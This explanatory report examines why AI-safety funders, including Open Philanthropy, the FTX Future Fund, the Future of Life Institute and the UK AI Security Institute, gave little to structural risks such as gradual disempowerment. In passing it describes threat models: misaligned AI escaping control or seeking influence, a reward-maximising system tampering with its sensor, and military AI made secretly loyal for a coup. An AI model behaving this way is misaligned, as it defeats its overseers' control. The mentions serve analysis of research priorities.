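# Why funders gave little to structural AI risks: doubts about tractability, and what changed after 2025

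## What structural AI risks are and how funders compare causes

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) come from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or malicious user. The best known is gradual human disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved works as designed.

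Governments fund work on the dangers of AI, as do safety funders, which are philanthropic funders whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. From 2015 onwards philanthropists, and later governments, concentrated on misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent, and on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Diffuse disempowerment received little money. One explanation is that funders doubted its tractability, meaning they did not expect extra money to solve much of the problem. This explanation could be wrong, because a funder may also pass over a problem if nobody applies for money to work on it, or if the funder considers the danger small. Judging the explanation requires knowing what structural risk covers and what funders mean when they call a problem tractable.

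### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, in the clearest cases with malice, such as for automated phishing. Accident covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

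Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. Timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this pressure helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war, even though the trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

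By their counterfactual test, a risk is structural to the extent that changing any one agent's behaviour would leave it roughly the same. By contrast, changing one malicious person's motives or access can lower the risk of misuse, and making one engineer more careful or competent can lower the risk of an accident. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

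Job applications are an everyday example of a structural risk. An applicant who writes letters with AI can apply to two hundred firms instead of ten. Firms then receive more letters than their staff can read, so they buy software to sort them, and applicants learn to write for the software. Software ends up screening letters that AI wrote and largely determines who gets an interview, although no program has malfunctioned and no one has acted in bad faith. An applicant who goes back to writing by hand gets fewer interviews, and a firm that drops its software has more letters than it can read. Only a change that binds many of them at once, such as a shared cap on applications, would alter the outcome.

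AI can change structure. For example, if AI improved data collection enough for one nuclear power to track another's submarines and missiles, the rival would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structure also shapes how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Each side may deploy such weapons even though it knows they are prone to accidents.

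Researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, later used a related division in a plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It splits the old category of accident into misalignment, where the system knew it was causing harm, and mistakes, where it did not. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented by correcting any one person or system. It warns that the areas overlap and that many concrete cases will be mixtures. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because each often needs its own approach and the remedy often requires new norms or institutions, which an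 AI developer is poorly placed to supply. That last reason need not apply to a foundation, which can pay for institutional work that a software company cannot do. Still, defining these risks by the absence of a single culprit quickly raises the question of who could act.

### Gradual disempowerment and power concentration

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) set out the concept in its present form. It describes people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, so people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces that work, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. This could happen even in a state that kept its elections and parliament, if AI profits funded its budget and AI systems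 drafted laws that no official could understand.

Power concentration is a different outcome, in which a small group gains extreme control through AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with high social impact, includes a case in which someone secretly makes military AI systems loyal to a small group, and the systems then carry out a coup. Someone is to blame in that case, whereas in gradual disempowerment control may pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general, including the systems' owners.

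The two categories overlap in places. Kulveit and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both describe governments that stop depending on their citizens' taxes because AI companies supply most of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a step towards a state that no longer needs to answer to people, while 80,000 Hours sees it as a way for huge AI companies to come to dominate politics. A grant to study that mechanism could count under either category, so the spending totals for each can depend on how such grants are classified.

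Identifiable actors also make it easier to name a policy lever, meaning an action a specific body could take in response to a finding, such as a rule, a tax or a spending decision. Against power concentration, 80,000 Hours can already propose auditing models for secret loyalties, writing contracts between AI companies and governments that keep either from gaining too much influence, and protecting whistleblowers better. It is less clear whom to audit when people gradually lose influence through millions of separate decisions to use a better tool.

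The word "disempowerment" also has a narrower sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, deals with "situational" disempowerment, in which an assistant, for example, distorts a user's picture of reality or leads the user to make value judgments that are not authentically their own. The study treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive, and connects the two through competition. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, and the assistants have skewed what those teams value, the skewed values will shape more and more important work. Research on such long-run questions is part of post-AGI governance, the study of how to run societies once AI can do most human work.

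### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many safety funders belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the uses of money and time that do the most good. Its standard framework for comparing problems has three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that it spent its first few years building a framework and choosing causes, and that it looked for causes that combined all three qualities. Tractability was therefore an explicit test for at least one large funder, though this doesn't show whether it decided the funding of any particular cause.

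In the quantitative version, each factor is a ratio:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the quantity a funder wants to know. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is greater when others spend less, because a dollar is then a larger proportional increase in the budget.

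In a made-up example of how the factors trade off, completely solving either of two problems would do 100 units of good, and a funder has an extra $1m to spend.

| | Large field | Small field |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 100 units | 100 units |
| Present spending per year | $500m | $10m |
| Share solved by doubling that spending | 5% | 1% |
| Proportional increase from an extra $1m | 0.2% | 10% |
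| Good done by the extra $1m | 100 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.01 units | 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 units |

Although the small field is five times less tractable, money still does ten times as much good there. It would be the worse choice only if doubling its budget would solve less than 0.1% of the problem. A funder who rejects it on tractability alone must therefore hold the strong belief that it is more than fifty times less tractable than the large field. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, but that anyone who calls one cause 100 times more tractable than another is implicitly claiming that the first is unusually tractable, that returns depart strongly from the normal pattern, or that there is no feasible plan for solving the second.

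Returns normally diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* considers this the most likely form of diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first. The table instead assumes that a tenth of a doubling achieves a tenth as much as a full doubling. On a logarithmic curve, the $1m would yield about 0.014 units in the large field and 0.14 in the small one, so the comparison hardly changes. But once the small field had grown to $100m a year, a further $1m would do no more good there than in the large field.

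A tenfold gap between causes is weak evidence that one should rank above the other. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and it regards a total difference of three points or less as closer to a tie. The score also depends on how the problem is defined. Many people in governments, courts and universities work against concentrated power in general, but 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen who work on the kind that AI might bring about. Its framework counts only this direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability, because people in neighbouring fields will already have tried many of the promising approaches. For structural AI risk, those fields probably include labour economics and competition law.

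The factors can also affect each other. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide to ageing, yet few institutes study how to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Low spending raises the cause's score on neglectedness, even though it partly results from other people's doubts about tractability. The spending figure alone does not show whether those doubts are justified.

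The arithmetic fails most clearly when a field is tiny. Suppose a problem worth 100 units attracts $100,000 a year, and doubling this would solve 1% of it. An extra $1m would increase funding by 1,000% and, under the linear formula, solve 10% of the problem, a thousand times the yield in the large field. But the field may consist of one researcher, with no second team to hire and nobody to supervise newcomers. The money would then sit unspent or go to people who relabel their existing work. A logarithmic curve lowers the estimate to about 3.5%, but it too assumes that somebody can use the money. 80,000 Hours concedes that returns might increase at very small scales, in which case a first grant achieves little directly but is useful because it trains people who can use the next one. It is unsure of this, since early work on an untouched problem also reveals whether the problem is easier than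 it looked.

### Three doubts behind the word "intractable"

People call a problem intractable for very different reasons. They may know of no intervention that would help, or know of one but see no one able to carry it out. Or they may expect to be unable to tell whether it worked. People raise all three doubts about structural risks, often in the same sentence.

The absence of a known intervention is the doubt that specialists in gradual disempowerment express most openly. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* finds it unclear what the best interventions are, and lists a possible lack of good solutions among the arguments against treating the problem as pressing. How much this should count depends on how hard anyone has looked. Of power concentration, 80,000 Hours says that it is too neglected for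 anyone to tell yet how tractable it is, because so few people have tried anything. An empty list of solutions after decades of well-funded search is evidence of a hard problem; after a few years of part-time work by a few dozen people, it is weak evidence of anything. (80,000 Hours is not a wholly independent judge of funders' priorities, since Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.)

A separate problem is the lack of an actor capable of carrying out even the partial remedies that have been proposed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They add that a country that gives up the economic gains from AI on its own may fall behind countries that do not, so success depends on international coordination. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a similar point, writing that the usual obstacle within a country is a regulator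 short of money and competence, while between countries no overarching authority can impose a solution. They did not conclude that the task was hopeless, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where states restrained a technology together, and they saw the difficulty as a reason to start early.

It is easier to tell whether an intervention worked against misuse than against structural risks. A developer can hire a red team, testers who play the attacker, to see whether they get past its safeguards. No such test exists for an economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the systems one would want to measure have no external reference point for how well they serve people, but they still propose indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*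 (2026) finds the same difficulty even within the armed forces alone, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and where the concept of such loss of control still needs a formal framework.

These doubts call for different grants. Research may produce an intervention where none exists, and diplomacy or institution-building may produce an actor to carry it out. Monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring human and AI influence to give warning, can help people tell what is happening. Resolving one doubt may not resolve the others. A good index of human influence would show whether a tax on AI revenue had worked, but it would not help a country that was afraid to adopt the tax alone. A funder that says only that structural risks seem intractable has therefore said little about what would change its mind.

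### From a comparison of problems to a grant

Funders choose among proposals, so a problem can score highly and still receive no grants. Applicants may submit a proposal unprompted or in response to a request for proposals, which is a funder's public call for applications with stated subjects and selection criteria. Funders usually want a theory of change, in which the applicant explains, step by step, how the work would reduce the risk.

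A test that detects deception in AI models might take only a few steps to have an effect. Researchers build the test, a developer runs it before release, and a model that fails goes back for further training. For an index of human influence over the economy, a statistical office might publish the index, a legislature might react when it falls, and a new measure might then reverse the fall. If no one can say what the legislature would do, no one can explain how the index would lead to that reversal. The index is also less valuable without a policy lever, because the value of information, the expected gain from a measurement, depends on the chance that the measurement changes a decision.

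The proposal must also clear the funding bar, the minimum expected return per dollar that the funder requires to make a grant. In the illustration above, a bar of 0.05 units per $1m would admit the small field and exclude the large one, and a bar of 0.5 would exclude both. A funder can therefore agree that structural risk is the better of two causes and still decline to fund it if other options offer a higher return.

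A cause can be worth funding even if the work has a low chance of success. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving 10% of it. By that measure, the 0.1% that the small field needs to match the large one could be a one-in-a-thousand chance that doubling its budget solves the whole problem. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that much of its work was "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The usual example of a hit is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which contributed to the Green Revolution in farming. A hits-based funder that declines work on structural risk because it will probably fail is departing from its own method, unless it also thinks that the chance of success is tiny, the benefit would be small, or other long shots are better.

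Hits-based giving depends on recognising a hit. Higher harvests were easy to see, whereas a society that kept its influence over AI might look much like one that had never been at risk of losing it. Work on misalignment has a similar problem, since a catastrophe that does not happen cannot be observed either, but funders can at least check whether a technique changes how a model behaves.

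## 2015 to 2024: philanthropists build portfolios around misalignment and misuse

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave far more to AI safety in these years than the other philanthropists it advised, and it wrote down many of its reasons. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2016 that Open Philanthropy had moved AI risk close to the top of its priorities that year. The documents behind that choice discuss tractability and AI's wider social effects separately, so they show whether the funder itself connected the two.

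### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Philanthropists' portfolios on misalignment and misuse began in 2015 with a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a subject to decide whether to study it further. The write-up, which now appears as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tiny field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mathematical work on safe AI, took in about $1.2m in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1m. Elon Musk had just given $10m to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, to pass on to researchers. About 300 applicants had asked it for nearly $100m in total.

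Open Philanthropy's investigation concentrated on two dangers. An advanced AI system might pursue a badly specified goal and escape control, or governments and others might use AI as a weapon or for social control. On the first, Open Philanthropy quoted Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised it. Steinhardt feared that people would hand more and more tasks to systems they could not understand, which could bring "a loss of sovereignty if autonomous systems are employed in executive-level functions" such as government. The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" described a similar risk ten years later. But Open Philanthropy treated Steinhardt's concern as one more reason to worry about losing control of AI systems. It listed technological unemployment among the concerns it had "not examined closely".

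Another adviser, Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu and later a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, raised a risk that was structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. If one country expected another to automate its military strategy, nuclear deterrence could become unstable before anyone used the technology. Amodei thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and also among the hardest to address. Coefficient Giving did not cite low tractability as a reason to leave the risk alone, but listed ways to reduce the danger from weaponised AI as a subject for further study.

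The decision came in May 2016, when Karnofsky, in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) had defined the term as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

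Tractability had long been Karnofsky's "biggest reservation" about AI risk as a whole. He thought the technology might be more than a century away, and that work on something so distant and poorly understood could be futile. He changed his mind partly because he came to think it might arrive much sooner, in which case existing methods could still be relevant. Researchers had also shown him technical problems that people could start on at once. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward might tamper with the sensor that records the reward, and nobody knew how to design one that reliably would not. He also believed that philanthropists were well placed to support a young field for years before it produced results.

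Karnofsky then divided the risks into misuse, accidents and "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. His main example of these other risks was automation that increases inequality and leaves many people with worse jobs. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to work on them because it expected them to develop gradually, so that people could respond as they appeared. It also considered them less extreme, less likely to cause a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected. Karnofsky added that this ranking could easily change.

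None of the three reasons is a doubt about tractability, and the first comes close to the opposite, since it assumes that society will be able to respond in time. The second depends on the example of worse jobs, a much milder outcome than a permanent loss of human influence over the state. He might not have made the same judgment about gradual disempowerment had he considered it.

Tractability may still have mattered without appearing on the list. Having technical problems that people could start on had helped to overcome doubts about accidents, and the post listed no such problems for AI's social effects. But the argument for patience applied to both, and Karnofsky noted that Open Philanthropy already took this slow approach to immigration policy and macroeconomic policy. He also conceded that AI risk offered few "shovel-ready" grants, and he committed scarce senior staff time to finding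 more. Open Philanthropy was therefore prepared to work on a cause of doubtful tractability when it thought the stakes were high enough. This suggests but does not prove that its view of the stakes did more than doubts about tractability to make social effects a lower priority.

Open Philanthropy's fear that talk of AI risk would bring premature regulation also gave it a reason to prefer technical research. In 2015 it guessed that technical work was particularly unlikely to have this effect, in contrast to social science, law and policy. A year later, Karnofsky worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention to it. Most work on structural risk belongs to the fields that caused this worry. The worry may have reduced funding for such work, but this is an inference, since the connection appears in neither document.

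The people Open Philanthropy consulted may have reinforced the preference. To test its plans, it asked to speak with 35 AI and machine learning researchers and held 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. These researchers could judge whether a technical problem was ready for work, but they had no special knowledge of whether a tax or a labour law could keep people influential. Karnofsky described no similar interviews with economists or political scientists.

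### What the early grants bought

The first substantial programme was broader than this reasoning suggests. In 2015 Open Philanthropy joined Musk in funding the Future of Life Institute's call for research. The call covered ways to verify, secure and control AI systems. It also had a list of economics topics, reproduced by Coefficient Giving, that included labour market forecasts, labour market policy and how a society with little employment could flourish. An economist interested in structural change could therefore have applied in the first year.

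Open Philanthropy's own large grants were more concentrated. Its published records list about $5.6m in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how machines can learn what people want, and $30m in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it gave $55m to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises policymakers on technology and national security. The portfolio therefore included policy as well as technical work, but the Georgetown centre's work on security only partly overlaps with the question of how AI might make citizens less necessary to the state.

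In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the programme's officer, Dewey (2017), divided the field into misalignment and "strategic risks", which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI. Arms races fit easily into the second category, but the division left little room for diffuse effects such as those of millions of employers replacing workers, because no single employer is influential.

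However, Open Philanthropy never dropped the category from its descriptions. After the programme had made more than 240 grants, the funder still listed "harmful societal effects" alongside misuse and accidents, and accepted that such risks could plausibly reach the level of a global catastrophe. It offered to fund technical research against accidents, and strategic and policy work to prepare society for major advances. A proposal on societal effects could have been submitted as policy work, but no part of the programme was specifically for such proposals.

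### Structural arguments already in print

An explanation of how people might gradually lose influence was available to funders before 2025. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2018, listed the erosion of human values through competition as a possible route to catastrophe, alongside lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers and misaligned AI. In the competition scenario, every firm or state repeatedly has to choose between what it values and what keeps it competitive. Those that choose their values lose ground, so whatever competes best comes to dominate over time, even if nobody wanted it.

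Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals that they cannot. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and an investor might grow richer on paper while losing control over resources. Because the measures work well at first, institutions come to depend on them. By the time the measures diverge from the real goals, people may no longer understand the systems well enough to correct them. The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is much closer to the usual concerns of misalignment research.

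*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, sorts AI's risks to society by who is accountable for them. One category covers harm from AI with so many creators that no one is uniquely responsible. In one of the paper's stories, companies automate their management one after another, until automated firms trade mainly with each other and people can no longer direct or stop them.

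Dafoe supplied research questions that a funder could pay someone to answer. Christiano mostly supplied a diagnosis, and Critch and Russell argued for combining technical and policy solutions. None of them proposed an intervention with a budget and a named body to carry it out, which gave grant-makers looking for one a real reason to hesitate, though they could still have funded plenty of work to find out whether such interventions existed.

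Money did reach the people who made structural arguments and the institutions around them. Open Philanthropy's 2024 *Request for proposals* on AI governance gave the fellowships of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's programme at Oxford, as an example of what it could fund. Karnofsky had listed technical problems from Christiano's blog posts among the promising ones in 2016, and Russell led the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start. These grants supported whole institutions or work on alignment, so they do not show how much money went to structural research. But they make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy passed over structural arguments because it had never met the people who made them.

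### Two possible exceptions

When the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100m that year and said it could in principle spend $1bn. It published a list of projects it wanted to support. CryptoPotato, a trade news site, counted more than 37, including new voting systems and responses to falling birth rates. The fund's interest in voting systems suggests that institutional problems in general did not put it off.

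Its AI grants were narrower. By its mid-2022 update on the EA Forum, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132m. Seventy-six of these, worth $20m, were for AI, and the examples it described were mostly alignment research and training for people who wanted to do it. Work that might bear on structural risk came under other headings: $8m for "epistemic institutions", $3m for "values and reflective processes" and $2m for relations between great powers. The total of $13m, about a tenth of the fund's spending, is a generous upper limit on its funding for structural AI risk, because many of these grants had little to do with AI. One of the larger ones, for example, paid for a forecasting centre.

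The Future Fund recognised power concentration as a danger. Its announcement of an essay contest later that year named two formidable problems that advanced AI could create. AI systems might take control from people, or those with the best AI might acquire massive power and misuse it. Of these problems, the contest's largest prizes covered only the first. The fund offered $1.5m to anyone who moved its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 3% or above 75%, and the same for a comparable change in its estimate of when AGI would arrive. Original analysis could earn $200,000, but there was no corresponding prize on concentrated power. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes, and its question about risk again covered only loss of control.

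The Future of Life Institute came closer to being an exception. In 2024 it offered up to $4m for projects against AI-driven power concentration. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* warned of monopolies and mass surveillance, which have identifiable culprits, but also of "rampant decision automation" that undermines people's ability to act for themselves. It invited work on how people could retain agency when their labour no longer has value, and on new ways to establish what the public wants. Much of this is structural risk, although the institute described it as power concentration.

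It funded 13 projects, at an average of about $310,000 each if it spent the full $4m. One team was to build an index of how AI helps to concentrate power under different kinds of government. Formation Research, a group that studies how power structures might become permanent, was to forecast the chance of various forms of "lock-in". Other grants went to investigative journalism, the treatment of national security in antitrust cases, and safeguards for AI models that anyone can download. Those safeguards mainly protect against misuse, so less than $4m went to structural work in the strict sense.

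The institute asked applicants for no more than 200 words on expected impact, and one of its aims was to learn who was working on the problem. Under those terms, it found more than a dozen projects it considered worth funding. This is evidence against the claim that there was nothing to fund, but it is little indication of whether the projects would work.

The sums remained small. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024 that philanthropists motivated by catastrophic AI risk together gave less than $200m a year. The institute's entire programme, with grants lasting up to three years, came to 2% of $200m. Outside this circle, the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024) also offered fellowships of up to $70,000 each on AI and market power, which is a matter of power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment.

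### The rules of Open Philanthropy's 2024 call

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on AI governance is the clearest written account of what a large safety funder would accept. It sought work in six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of models and the security of their underlying files;
- government policy, in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out;
- the policies of leading AI companies;
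- international governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, meaning research on how advanced AI might arrive and cause harm.

Exceptional proposals on other subjects could also succeed if they were relevant to catastrophic risk. The main exclusion was governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", because Open Philanthropy wanted work on effects of the scale of transformative AI. These criteria did not rule out structural risk. Open Philanthropy's definition compares transformative AI to the industrial revolution, which changed the structure of society. A footnote listed risks including faster technological progress that disrupts global institutions, perhaps irreversibly. It also listed permanent human disempowerment, but only if caused by misaligned systems.

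At the first stage, reviewers looked mainly at the theory of change and the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. For research, they also hoped that the results could have important implications for strategy, company policy or government policy. Open Philanthropy suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have "concrete implications for strategy or policy". It described this as useful but not compulsory, and it expected successful projects to have many of the desired features but not all.

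Two invented proposals show how the rules would work. In the first, an established institute asks for $800,000 a year for two years to test whether new AI models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would send developers the results before the models are released. In the second, a university team asks for $400,000 a year for ten years to survey 5,000 managers and civil servants annually about which decisions they delegate to AI and whether they could still take them back.

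| | Test for dangerous capabilities | Ten-year survey of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area | Technical AI governance, which lists model evaluations as an example | Strategic analysis and threat modelling, if the team makes the case |
| Relevance to catastrophe | Direct, since biological weapons are on the list of risks | Indirect, since most answers concern ordinary office decisions |
| Theory of change | A model fails and the developer adds safeguards or delays release | Delegation rises and somebody responds, but the team cannot say who or how |
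| Concrete implications | A pass or a failure bears on whether to release the model | A rise of five points supports no particular rule |
| Usual first grant: $200,000 to $2m a year for one or two years | Fits | Fits in annual cost but not in length |

The first proposal also has a weak step, because a developer may ignore a bad result, but unlike the survey it has a policy lever. The survey therefore loses most clearly on its theory of change and its implications. This amounts to a doubt about tractability, although the criteria do not use the word.

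A reviewer with no doubts about tractability could still have turned the survey down. Its link to catastrophe was indirect, which counted against its importance. Its length conflicted with Open Philanthropy's usual practice of starting with a grant of one or two years and renewing it if the work went well. Two years would pay for two annual surveys, enough for a baseline and one comparison but not for a trend. The team might also have had a thin track record, because so few people had worked on the subject.

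The same team could have had a reasonable chance under strategic analysis and threat modelling with a different design. It might ask for two years instead of ten and test one step in the argument for gradual disempowerment: whether offices that delegate decisions to AI lose the ability to make them without it. It could state what each result would mean before collecting any data. Finding that almost every office could still make these decisions without AI would weaken the threat model, and a funder could move money elsewhere. If half of the offices that decide on welfare benefits could not, a government's purchasing department could require suppliers to maintain a manual alternative. The first finding has implications for strategy and the second for policy, so either would meet the test. The team could then seek a renewal for a longer survey.

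Open Philanthropy did not object to monitoring in general. Its request for proposals gave examples such as a database of AI incidents, a website to track companies' safety commitments, and tools to monitor what AI systems can do. The Future Fund had also set aside up to $250,000 to repeat a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Funders were willing to pay for repeated measurement, but they chose to measure AI systems, AI companies and expectations about AI rather than how much influence people still had.

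The suggested reading in the 2024 call had a similar emphasis, covering timelines, takeover by misaligned AI, model evaluations and the safety policies of AI companies. Neither *What failure looks like* nor Critch and Russell's taxonomy was listed, though one entry led to a longer list of research. Open Philanthropy told applicants that knowing its broad perspective would probably improve their chances, so someone planning a structural project might reasonably have concluded that it was a poor fit and not applied. It is not known how often this happened.

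The criteria are documented, but their effect on structural proposals has to be inferred. Open Philanthropy told applicants it would not give feedback on most initial submissions, so many unsuccessful applicants never learned which criterion they had failed. Its call also gave no breakdown of applications by subject, so a shortage of structural grants could reflect either rejections or too few applicants.

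In October 2024, applications had overwhelmed Open Philanthropy's staff, and it raised its bar for proposals, regardless of subject, rather than close the call. It acknowledged that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have investigated. A borderline project on structural risk could therefore be rejected because nobody had time to find out whether it was tractable. The call stayed open until January 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced its end.

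## 2023 to 2026: government grants for AI safety and societal resilience

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Institute tests advanced AI models and has also funded outside researchers since 2024. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), it acknowledged that it had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause inadvertent harm, although the risks also depended on the systems and infrastructure around those models. It then opened a grant programme for that wider subject. The programme is the clearest case of a government inviting work on AI's effects on society, so it helps show why such work stayed small.

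### What a public funder has to show

Officials who spend public money have to justify it to ministers, auditors and Parliament, whereas a foundation can fund work on a hunch if its donors agree. Officials normally need to show that the subject falls within their department's remit, that the grant buys something specific, and that somebody can check the result. The AI Security Institute applied versions of all three requirements in its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants had to stay within the Institute's remit and show "clear pathways to impact". The Institute paid at the end of a project, after approving a final evaluation report, though it would consider staged payments as work was completed.

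The remit makes it harder to fund work on diffuse risks, because no single department is responsible for them. In Britain the Treasury sets taxes, another ministry runs the benefits system, and the Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If a team wanted to study whether a state that depends on taxes from AI companies would still answer to its citizens, officials in each department could reasonably say that the question belonged to another department. But ministers can change a remit, and they widened the Institute's remit in 2024.

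Grant applicants can specify a deliverable more easily than the required pathway to impact. A survey of how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, for example, produces a dataset and a report whether or not anyone acts on them. The pathway to impact resembles the theory of change that philanthropic funders ask for, and is just as hard to provide for a slow trend.

Auditors can confirm that a team did the work it promised, but not that the work made society safer. This is true of both alignment projects and surveys, so requiring an auditable result doesn't favour either subject as long as officials audit the work rather than the outcome. Payment in arrears may matter more in practice, since a university can cover a year of salaries while it waits to be paid and a three-person non-profit may not be able to.

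The Challenge Fund required applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This condition favours neglected subjects, because applicants can easily argue this when hardly anyone else funds the work.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, announced the wider programme at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. The government promised up to £8.5m for research on how society could adapt to AI, with further money for the most promising projects (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*). One example it gave was curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them.

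Britain had a new government by the time applications opened on 15 October. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4m, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest to follow in later phases. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the grants as a way to build public trust so that the country could adopt AI faster. A project likely to conclude that public offices should adopt AI more slowly would have suited that aim poorly, although the rules did not exclude it.

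The call was broad. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* suggested work on trust in democratic processes, on market structure, and on how "existing power dynamics" shape people's reliance on AI. Its labour-market topics included the question of which interventions would encourage firms to use AI alongside workers instead of replacing them, making workers across the income range more valuable. This question comes close to addressing the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment.

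The Institute also asked for tools to monitor systemic risks, which it listed first among its examples. Its one detailed sample problem was how to classify and monitor reliance on AI for legal and medical information. It noted that public bodies lacked data on how much people used AI for such advice, and that nobody had proposed structural indicators for law or medicine like those that existed for online information. The British government was therefore willing, at least on paper, to pay for measuring how far people depended on AI, while Open Philanthropy's call of the same year gave examples of measuring AI systems and AI companies.

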